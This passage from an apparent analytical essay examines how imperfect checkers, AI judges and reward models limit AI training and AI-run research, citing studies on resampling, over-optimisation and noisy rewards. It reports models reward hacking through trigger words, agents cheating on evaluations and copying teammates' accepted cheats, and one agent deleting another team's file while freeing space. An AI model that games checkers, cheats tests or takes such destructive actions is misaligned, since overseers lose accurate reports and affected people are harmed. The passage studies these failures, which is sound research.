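Real checkers vary widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on competition mathematics. A program that compared answers with a key rejected 10.4% of correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the model answering the questions were right 1% of the time, only 2.5% of the answers this judge accepted would be correct.

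A stronger model can also be harder to check. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge with no answer key that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. Suppose the weak model was right 20% of the time and the strong one 40%, and the judge accepted 95% of right answers from both. Then 43% of accepted answers would be right for either model, so doubling the model's accuracy would not make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

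### Trying again until something passes

Developers often have a model keep trying until its answer passes a test. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this method by having weak and strong models write solutions to short programming problems. They kept the solutions that passed the standard tests and ran those through much larger sets of tests. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing solutions that were wrong. Some models' passing solutions were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

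The researchers also counted the harm from accepting wrong code. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if the attempts were free.

This happens because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model faces 100 easy problems, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 1% of the time. The tests accept every right solution and 5% of wrong ones. After one attempt at each problem, the tests have accepted 91 right solutions and about five wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until every problem has a passing solution, the totals are 116 right and 84 wrong. A passing solution to any given problem is as likely to be right as before, but the later passes come mostly from hard problems, where most passing solutions are wrong.

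Stroebl and colleagues used older models and tests written by people. Newer models would start with a higher p, which would move the limit but not remove it. The limit disappears only when f is zero, as with a sound proof checker.

Extra attempts are more useful when the checker gives a score, because a laboratory can then raise the pass mark. Suppose a higher pass mark reduces t from 95% to 9.5% and f from 1% to 0.01%. With a model that is right 1% of the time, 91% of accepted answers are right, and ten times as many attempts make up for the right answers that the stricter mark rejects. More compute then improves accuracy, but only if the checker's highest scores are its most reliable ones. Gupta and Joshi cite theoretical work showing that this property sets the limit, and that results from a small number of attempts cannot predict it.

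### Combining weak checkers

If one checker with f = 1% is not good enough, a laboratory could require two such checkers to accept an answer. If their mistakes are independent, both would accept a wrong answer 0.01% of the time and a right one 90% of the time. Adding the second check would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 49% to 99%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tests Weaver, a more careful version of this idea that combines the scores of many weak verifiers. The paper fits curves to the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model as the number of attempts per question grows. On a set of college-level questions, the chance that at least one attempt is right levels off near 99%. Accuracy levels off at 72% when the most common answer is chosen and at 84% with Weaver, which therefore closes a little under half of the gap between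 72% and 99%. On another set, Weaver's curve levels off at 69%, slightly below the 72% for a simpler combination of verifiers. These limits are extrapolations, so the difference between 69% and 72% may mean little.

Later work suggests why the gains are smaller than the calculation for two checkers predicts. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judge models carried about as much information as two independent ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Correcting for these shared mistakes closed at most 11% of the gap between the nine models and independent judges. Another method beat a simple majority vote on most benchmarks, but nobody has tried either method in training.

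A weak checker can still help if it isn't used to reject answers outright. In another study, researchers trained models on the most common answer to each question, using a checker to weight each vote. Only 25–39% of the answers the checker approved were right, yet weighted voting beat plain voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer the checker rejected made the results worse.

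### Over-optimisation

When a laboratory picks the highest-scoring of many answers, or trains a model to score highly, it selects for the evaluator's mistakes as well as for quality. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models.

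They measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For picking the best of n answers,

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

True quality, R, starts at 0 and follows one of two curves:

- Best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

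The constants α and β depend on the imitator. To find the peak of the first curve, write it as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

At that distance, R is α²/(4β), the maximum possible with this evaluator. At twice that distance, R is back to 0, with all the gains lost. The second curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the first curve peaks at d = 2, where R is 1, which takes about 147 answers per question. R falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, so a laboratory that overshoots the peak wastes a lot of compute before R falls much. An evaluator with half the β would double the highest possible R.

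The best-of-n curve predicts results beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it using up to 1,000 answers per question, then used it to predict results with up to 60,000. Larger imitators, and imitators trained on more comparisons, allowed higher true quality, but making the model that wrote the answers five times larger hardly changed the distance at which quality peaked. These findings support the evaluation thesis, but Gao and colleagues could improve the imitators with more compute and data because a machine supplied the true ratings for almost nothing. For legal advice, a laboratory would have to pay lawyers for those ratings.

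*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimization.

Random noise alone doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider an evaluator whose score is true quality plus independent noise, both following a normal distribution. Each extra point of score then brings

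V / (V + N)

points of true quality, where V is the variance of quality and N is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the laboratory gets half of the improvement it sees, but it goes on getting half however hard it optimises. Since true quality did fall in the experiments, the imitators must have made mistakes of a worse sort, such as giving high scores to some unusual answers that were bad.

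### Training on wrong rewards

Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks shows the same difference between random and exploitable mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker's mistakes are random. In their simplest model, p changes during training at the rate

η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)², where J = t − f

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, and the model eventually learns to answer correctly every time. If J is zero, the model learns nothing. If J is negative, it gets steadily worse. As long as J stays above zero, the checker's mistakes change how long training takes but not the final result.

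The checker from the start of this section, with t = 95% and f = 1%, has a J of 0.94. By this formula, a model that is right 1% of the time learns from it about two thirds as fast as it would from a perfect checker, and the difference shrinks as the model improves. Half of the answers the checker accepts at that accuracy are wrong, which makes it poor for screening finished answers. It is still good for training, because training needs only a tendency to reward the better attempts. As p rises, the accepted answers also become more reliable.

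Experiments broadly agree when researchers add the mistakes at random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on basic Python problems. They reversed the test results for some groups of attempts, where a group is all the attempts at one problem. Reversing 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, though the confidence interval allows for a loss of nearly three. Reversing 30% lowered it by about two points, and performance dropped clearly at 40%. Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, so a reversed group pushes the model in the wrong direction. With 20% of groups reversed, 80% push the right way and 20% push the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the original push.

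Mistakes about individual attempts did more damage than mistakes about whole groups, because they distort the comparison within a group. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual attempts gave a best average score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for reversing 10% of whole groups and 0.900 for clean rewards.

They also replaced the tests with judge models that predicted whether the code would pass. The untrained model scored 0.487. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised this to 0.871, achieving 93% of the gain from real tests, while a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to only 0.704, or 53% of the gain. The exact figures are uncertain because there was only one run for each judge. Still, the larger judge needed only more compute to run, so in this case compute made up for most of the missing evaluation.

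Tolerance for wrong rewards depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with up to 30% of rewards wrong as with clean rewards. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models got worse at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

The results for Qwen in mathematics may be misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Another study found that the same model could complete over half of the test problems from their opening words, which suggests that it had seen them before. Training may have brought out what the model already knew. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

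*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that randomly reversing a checker's verdicts is a poor imitation of real checkers, because most follow fixed rules and repeat the same mistakes. When its experiments replaced correct answers in the answer key with the model's own wrong answers, the model's score fell by 1.5 points with 10% of the key wrong and by 9.8 points with all of it wrong.

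The damage is far worse when the model can learn to trigger the mistake. This table gives examples from the survey.

| Mistake in the reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random reversal on 40% of questions, Qwen | 72.0% right, compared with 75.9% for clean rewards |
| Random reversal on 30% of questions, Llama | Performance collapses |
| Accepts wrong answers that begin with "Certainly" | Stops improving at 64.3% |
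| Accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | 0.6% right, compared with 85.6% for clean rewards |
| Judge is fooled by phrases that introduce reasoning | 94% of outputs become "Thought Process:" |

Llama collapsed even though J was still 0.4, so J should not be relied on too much. The last three rows show a different problem, in which the checker wrongly rewards answers that contain a particular trigger. Very few answers may contain it at first, so a test of the checker before training would show a tiny f. But each time the model produces the trigger, it earns a reward and becomes more likely to use it again, and f rises until most answers exploit the mistake. In the controlled experiments behind the "Certainly" and "python" results, the damage depended on how often the model used the trigger before training and how much reward it gained by doing so. A trigger that worked only half the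 time did no harm.

Better verifiers often improve results surprisingly little when the model has no loopholes to exploit. One verifier in the survey was far more accurate than a standard mathematics checker, but training with it raised scores by only 0.8 points. In another study, using a small model to recheck every rejected answer raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. On such tasks, a laboratory might do better to spend additional money on something else.

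### How often models cheat now

Reward hacking persists, but its frequency varies widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using.

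| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

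The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom models is clear. Leading models can do well without cheating often, which is evidence that stronger training need not bring more cheating. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself.

A low rate on these scenarios does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

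The acceptance formula assumes that attempts are independent. In a team of agents that read each other's work, one accepted cheat can make every later attempt more likely to be wrong, so making more attempts could lower the share of accepted answers that are right.

These rates may also be too low, because cheating that nobody notices counts as success. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people and judge models can both miss cheating, and so plants loopholes in coding tasks and uses a program to detect when they are used. The program catches every use of a planted loophole, but not of one the designers overlooked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own capability tests and found it in all of them, as reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

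Closing a known loophole can be very cheap. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated process repaired nine of 11 coding tasks that had exploitable graders, for a total of $3.60. In another, stricter graders cut cheating by agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks the agents completed.

### Caps and taxes

If more compute or a better model can make up for a checker's mistakes, those mistakes make progress more expensive but don't stop it. The patch team from the first section could merge every patch that passed its checker once only one in 1,000 of those was faulty. If 80% of its agents' patches are good and an automatic checker passes 95% of the good ones, the checker has to catch 99.6% of the faulty ones. If better agents make 99% of patches good, it needs to catch only about 91%. Improving the agents therefore makes checking much easier, provided their remaining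 mistakes don't become harder to spot.

The checker's mistakes limit progress when further effort only finds more of them. At the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, a laboratory cannot improve its model by optimising harder against the same evaluator. This is the strongest support the mathematics gives to the claim that evaluation is the binding constraint, and it applies most clearly to tasks that depend on judges and rubrics. Even there, a better judge may not be enough, because the rubric itself can be wrong. In one study of medical rubrics, training against a weak judge raised the undeserved share of newly awarded points from 39% to 65%. Training against a strong judge caused no such increase, but when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts.

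A laboratory can raise the cap by collecting new judgements as the model changes. In the experiments with trigger words, using a fully reliable checker on every tenth training step meant that progress was delayed rather than permanently stalled. Preventing a collapse required a reliable check on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger.

Suppose automatic grading accounts for 1% of the cost of training, and a reliable check costs 100 times as much as an automatic one. Using the reliable check on a tenth of the steps would raise the total cost by about 10%, and using it on half of them would raise it by about 50%. A laboratory would pay either amount for a model that keeps improving. But if the reliable check is a two-year medical trial, no amount of money would let the laboratory run it on half the steps, and the cap on the model's improvement remains until the results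 come in.

Choosing carefully what to check can also make a small number of reliable judgements more useful. In one study of models that learned from their own most common answers, supplying correct answers for a carefully chosen 20% of the problems prevented a collapse, but supplying them for a random 20% did not.

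## Whether AI systems can do the checking themselves

If each new model were better at checking work as well as doing it, the compute used to improve models would also improve evaluation, and the shortage of evaluation would resolve without separate effort. Whether this happens depends on how hard checking is compared with doing the work, and on whether a model's judgement keeps up with the work it has to judge.

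### Is checking easier than doing?

One of Wei's examples of easy checking is sudoku, which takes many attempts to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid by its rows, columns and boxes. Jan Leike, who then led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, based a research plan on such cases. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) calls the idea that evaluation is easier than generation "a very general principle".

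In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

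The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects that this intuition comes from a biased sample. NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops. In a commenter's simpler example, multiplying two large primes takes an instant, but someone who sees only the product may have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

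Several replies to Wentworth argue that the checker can ask for work that is easier to check. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. A buyer who is given only the product of two primes can ask for the primes. This works well with an honest supplier. Wentworth answers that a dishonest one would look for submissions that seem obviously fine but aren't, so the checker has to be right about everything the supplier might send.

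The two sides also disagree about what follows for software security. It is hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a hole once someone points to it, so one AI system could search for holes in another's code. But fixing every hole the search finds doesn't show that none is left, because there is usually no short proof that code has no flaws. Wentworth adds that people would rarely notice a flaw too subtle to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that such flaws are rare.

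Training can have the same effect as a dishonest supplier without anyone intending it. In reward over-optimisation, a model increasingly produces answers that its evaluator wrongly accepts. Leike's principle that checking an answer is easier than producing one may hold for a fixed set of answers but fail once a model has trained against the checker. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike concedes some exceptions (for example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature) but maintains that checking is easier in academic research.

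Checking work can also be easier than doing it without being easy, as one reply to Wentworth points out. If checking a year-long research project takes a tenth of the effort of doing it, the check still takes five weeks. Once AI can do the project in a day, those five weeks make up nearly all of the delay.

### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. For a generator G and a checker V, it is

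gap(G, V) = Q(G filtered by V) − Q(G)

Q(G) is the average quality of G's answers. The other term is the average after V has discarded the answers it rates poorly, or given them less weight. If V simply accepts or rejects answers to a single question, the acceptance formula from the last section gives

gap = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p

As before, p is the share of answers that are right, t is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The gap is positive whenever t exceeds f. If p is 40%, t is 90% and f is 40%, then 60% of accepted answers are right and the gap is 20 points. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap of more than one point, so Song and colleagues also divide the gap by the room for improvement, 1 − p. In the example, this relative gap is one third.

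In one study, models that had only been pretrained wrote 128 answers to each question and then scored their own answers. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from this. When larger models explained their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gain from self-scoring rose steadily with the compute used in pretraining. Each tenfold increase in compute seemed to add about the same amount.

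This is some of the most direct evidence that the shortage resolves itself, though slowly and not for every task. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models gained, even though sudoku solutions are easy to check. Filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. When models trained on the answers they had selected, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds for models of every size.

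*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) offers an explanation for why the gap closes. In its model, the gap drives improvement in both solving and checking, but solving improves faster. Suppose solving gains three points for every point that checking gains. A gap of 20 points then closes after solving has gained 30 points and checking 10. If both improved equally fast, the gap would stay open and improvement would continue. The model assumes that solving improves faster, so it can't show that checking must fall behind.

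Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) qualify the result for trivia in *The Future of Facts*. They trained small models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could recognise a right answer before they could produce it. These models were shown the right answer, while Song's could only choose among their own answers, which doesn't help if none of them is right. Davidson and colleagues also found that when they replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A checker that did this would pass outdated claims in any fast-moving field.

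Later work on models trained to reason seems to contradict Song and colleagues. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. But these models already check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for older families. A small gain can therefore mean either that a model checks answers poorly or that it already checked them while answering. Counting phrases is a crude test, since a model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything.

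*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a less reassuring reason for small gaps. It reports the test described in the last section, in which a judge missed a far larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. Wrong solutions from weak models often contradicted themselves, while those from strong models followed consistently from an early mistake. The judges also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On hard problems, 39% of their rejections of correct answers involved a mistake in their own solution. A judge that has to redo the work gets no benefit from checking being easier than solving. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%, even as their own problem-solving improved. The strongest judge in the study was GPT-4o, so the 65% figure will have changed since,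 but the pattern may still hold.

### Judging research ideas

Most of these tests use questions with a known answer, where a laboratory needs an AI judge least. Chen and colleagues trace the early case for using AI judges on other questions to MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two projects that compared models' verdicts on chatbot conversations with people's and found about 80% agreement. The judges' verdicts also depended on the order of the answers, and the judges favoured long answers and their own. A developer can cancel the order bias by showing each pair in both orders, but the other two biases are harder to remove.

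In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell a sound research plan from a flawed one before anyone runs the experiments, a skill closer to research taste. They took 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and removed the results, leaving the hypothesis and the experimental plan. The reviewers' soundness scores served as the answer key. Twelve models judged each plan twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a strict one telling them to call a plan unsound unless it was clearly strong. The table gives the percentage of plans that each of several models approved.

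| Model | Sound plans, ordinary prompt | Unsound plans, ordinary prompt | Sound plans, strict prompt | Unsound plans, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 94.5 | 25.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 86.2 | 55.1 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1 | 74.0 | 35.9 | 10.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 27.8 |
| Average of all twelve | 91.8 | 74.0 | 36.2 | 19.9 |

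The difference between the two approval rates, t − f, measures how well a judge discriminates. It averaged 18 points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models approve fewer ideas but didn't improve their ability to tell sound ideas from unsound ones. If one in ten of a laboratory's ideas were sound, 12% of the ideas approved under the ordinary prompt would be sound, and 17% under the strict one. Such a filter would save the laboratory very little compute.

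The table also supports the optimists. With the ordinary prompt, the difference was only 4 points for GPT-4o but 39 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. Under the strict prompt, however, GPT-5.4 rejected every plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro discriminated between plans slightly worse than its predecessor. A laboratory could hardly rely on a model whose judgments depend so much on the wording of the prompt.

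Conference reviewers saw the full papers, including the results, so some plans may have had flaws that no one could see in advance. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the plans without the results. With the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 65% of the plans that the researchers called unsound. But only one researcher judged each plan, and nobody has measured how well people would do on the same test. A good human reviewer might not do much better than 39 points. GPT-5.4 can spot gross errors. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound plans, its approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

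### When the judge shares the model's mistakes

Random mistakes by a judge mostly slow training down, but mistakes that the judge shares with the model can become permanent. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. If the model judges its own answers and scores the wrong one higher, training pushes the 70% towards 100% and the right answer disappears. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. They cite a study in which rewards based on a model's confidence were too high for its most confident mistakes.

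Song and colleagues may have seen the same process. After rounds of self-training, their models were more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. One explanation they suggest is that the models failed to identify rare correct answers as correct, so training stopped the models from producing them.

Lu and colleagues found that the more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Training Qwen models to reason made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging answers from other model families. A laboratory can therefore improve its checking by using another developer's model, but the improvement is limited because even the leading judge models tend to make the same mistakes.

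In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models revised their own answers for ten rounds. The 144 runs used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half of the runs included one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round. In the runs without a check, the edit distance between successive versions, a measure of how much of the text changed, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. In the runs with a check, it rose from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four.

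The experiment is less decisive than Chen and colleagues suggest when they treat it as a direct demonstration of their thesis about evaluators. A model that has found the right answer and stopped editing has the same low edit distance as one stuck on a wrong answer. DeVilling does report that accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly without the check, which supports the claim that self-criticism stalls. The rebound is weaker evidence, because a model will rewrite its answer once a mistake is found, whether or not the new version is better.

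### Building better judges

The judges in most of these experiments were general-purpose models given a prompt. Researchers have since tried to build better judges. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 82% of the papers on self-evaluation date from 2026.

One approach is to replace an overall verdict with narrower questions. Some of the 2026 systems break a score into yes-or-no items that a person can audit. Others write their own rubrics, which are approaching the quality of rubrics written by experts. If that holds up, rubric-based training will need much less expert labour, but the rubrics may still test for the wrong things. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which compares graders for coding agents, argues that any verifier is "only a proxy for human intent" and that training widens the difference between the two.

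A second approach is to train models specifically to judge. Process reward models learn to score each step of a solution, so they can catch correct answers reached through bad reasoning. SEVA, a newer verifier, provides evidence and a confidence level with its verdict, which an agent can act on when it fails. Larger judge models also do better, as Plesner and colleagues found when they used judge models in place of real tests.

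The most ambitious systems improve the judge and the model together. A fixed judge becomes easier to exploit as the model learns how it scores, but changing the judge constantly leaves the model without a stable target. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which handles this by evolving its agents and evaluators together in limited stages. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such systems stabilize or compound their own biases.

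It will be hard to tell whether AI systems can do the checking themselves, because researchers need verdicts they already trust to show that an AI judge has improved. They can use an answer key in mathematics, but they would have to wait years to learn which judge was right about a research direction. The evidence for better judges will therefore probably stay strongest in areas with answer keys, where laboratories need those judges least.

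### An impossibility theorem

No automatic judge can be right about every possible upgrade, however well it is trained. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this in a simple model. An AI system is a program, p, that proposes a replacement, q. A gate, which is also a program, must always finish and either accept or reject q. Every program has a true score, which may be impossible to compute. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the program eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them.

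The theorem is that no gate can be both. The proof constructs an upgrade that does the opposite of whatever the gate expects:

1. Take a program p with a score of 0.
2. Write q so that it begins by running the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. A classic result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. It is no better than p, so the gate is not sound.
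4. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1. It is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

The theorem still holds if the gate makes random choices and may err up to a third of the time, or if it only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. A gate can have either guarantee alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful sound gate accepts only upgrades that come with a mathematical proof, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The theorem doesn't cover gates that consult a person, because a person isn't a program in this model, but that isn't evidence that people judge any better.

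The guarantees hold again if the gate limits in advance how long each program may run and how many proposals it will consider. It can then run every proposal up to the time limit and pick one that scores higher than p. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole gate inside itself and would run out of time.

But the gate now guarantees only the score within the time limit. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, all too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each upgrade makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. Five such upgrades would all pass the gate, raising the measured score from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

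None of this determines how fast real systems improve, and Moser and colleagues don't claim that it does. The theorem shows that every gate will fail on at least one upgrade, but not how often such upgrades turn up. Programmers write programs that they know will stop, even though no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Similarly, a laboratory doesn't need to catch every improvement. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed upgrades are real improvements, and the gate accepts half of those and one in 1,000 of the rest. It then accepts 50 good upgrades and about one bad one. This gate is neither sound nor complete, but the system will improve quickly unless one bad upgrade cancels the gains from 50 good ones. The theorem can't be used to estimate these rates, or how they change as the model proposing the upgrades learns what the gate accepts.

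## What limits AI research done by AI

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research, and they have published figures on how well this works. Each stage of a research project calls for a different judgement. For example, a researcher who suspects that language models learn faster when trained on easy text before hard text has to decide whether the question is worth a week, design a comparison, write the code, train two small models, interpret the results, and then decide whether to use the idea in a large training run.

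| Stage | What someone has to judge | When a reliable verdict arrives | What else can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Whether the answer would matter | Months or years later | A lack of good ideas |
| Designing the experiment | Whether it can answer the question | Often only after it has run | Not knowing what others have tried |
| Writing the code | Whether it does what the design requires | Within minutes, given good tests | Programming skill |
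| Running it | Whether the run is healthy | Within minutes or hours | Chips |
| Interpreting the results | Whether the difference is real, and what caused it | After repeat runs | Chips and knowledge of the subject |
| Deciding whether to scale up | Whether the gain will survive in a large model | After a large run | Chips |

A shortage of evaluation seems most likely to limit research at the first stage. At the last two stages, researchers can usually get more reliable evaluations by running more experiments, so a lack of compute is the main limit on evaluation there.

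### Writing code and running experiments

Most of the published evidence is about the middle of this loop. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated in a second report, published in November, that agents working without help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

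Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. If success depended mainly on how easy the work is to check, the serving tasks should probably have had the higher rate. A program can measure whether new serving code is faster and gives the same answers, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to be especially useful for making inference efficient. Serving code may be harder to write, or researchers may give agents only the hardest parts of it.

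To measure success for its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past sessions and counted only tasks whose outcome the agent could establish. The excluded tasks are likely to be the hardest to check, so the success rate leaves out some of the work that matters most to whether evaluation is the binding constraint. OpenAI changed its method for the November figures and warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they have learned which tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even without better models.

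How much a researcher gains from agents depends on how often the agents succeed and how long their work takes to check. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, spends half an hour checking each result, catches every failure, and redoes the failed tasks personally.

| Agents' success rate | Hours spent checking | Hours spent redoing | Speed-up | Speed-up if checks were instant |
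|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 50 | 231 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| 46% | 50 | 162 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 3.75 | 10 |

At a success rate of 46%, instant checks would raise the speed-up from 1.42 to 1.85, but agents that never failed would raise it to 6. Instant checks would help more than perfect agents only once the success rate passed 83%. On these assumptions, the agents' lack of skill was still holding OpenAI back more than slow checking in October, but the balance will shift if success rates keep rising. OpenAI predicts more generally that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

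The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents do an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher per day. A researcher who only checked this work would have about ten minutes for each agent hour. Much of the output may never need reading, since agents spend hours on failed attempts and routine monitoring. But over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

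Agents have also removed some old bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

### What researchers would give up

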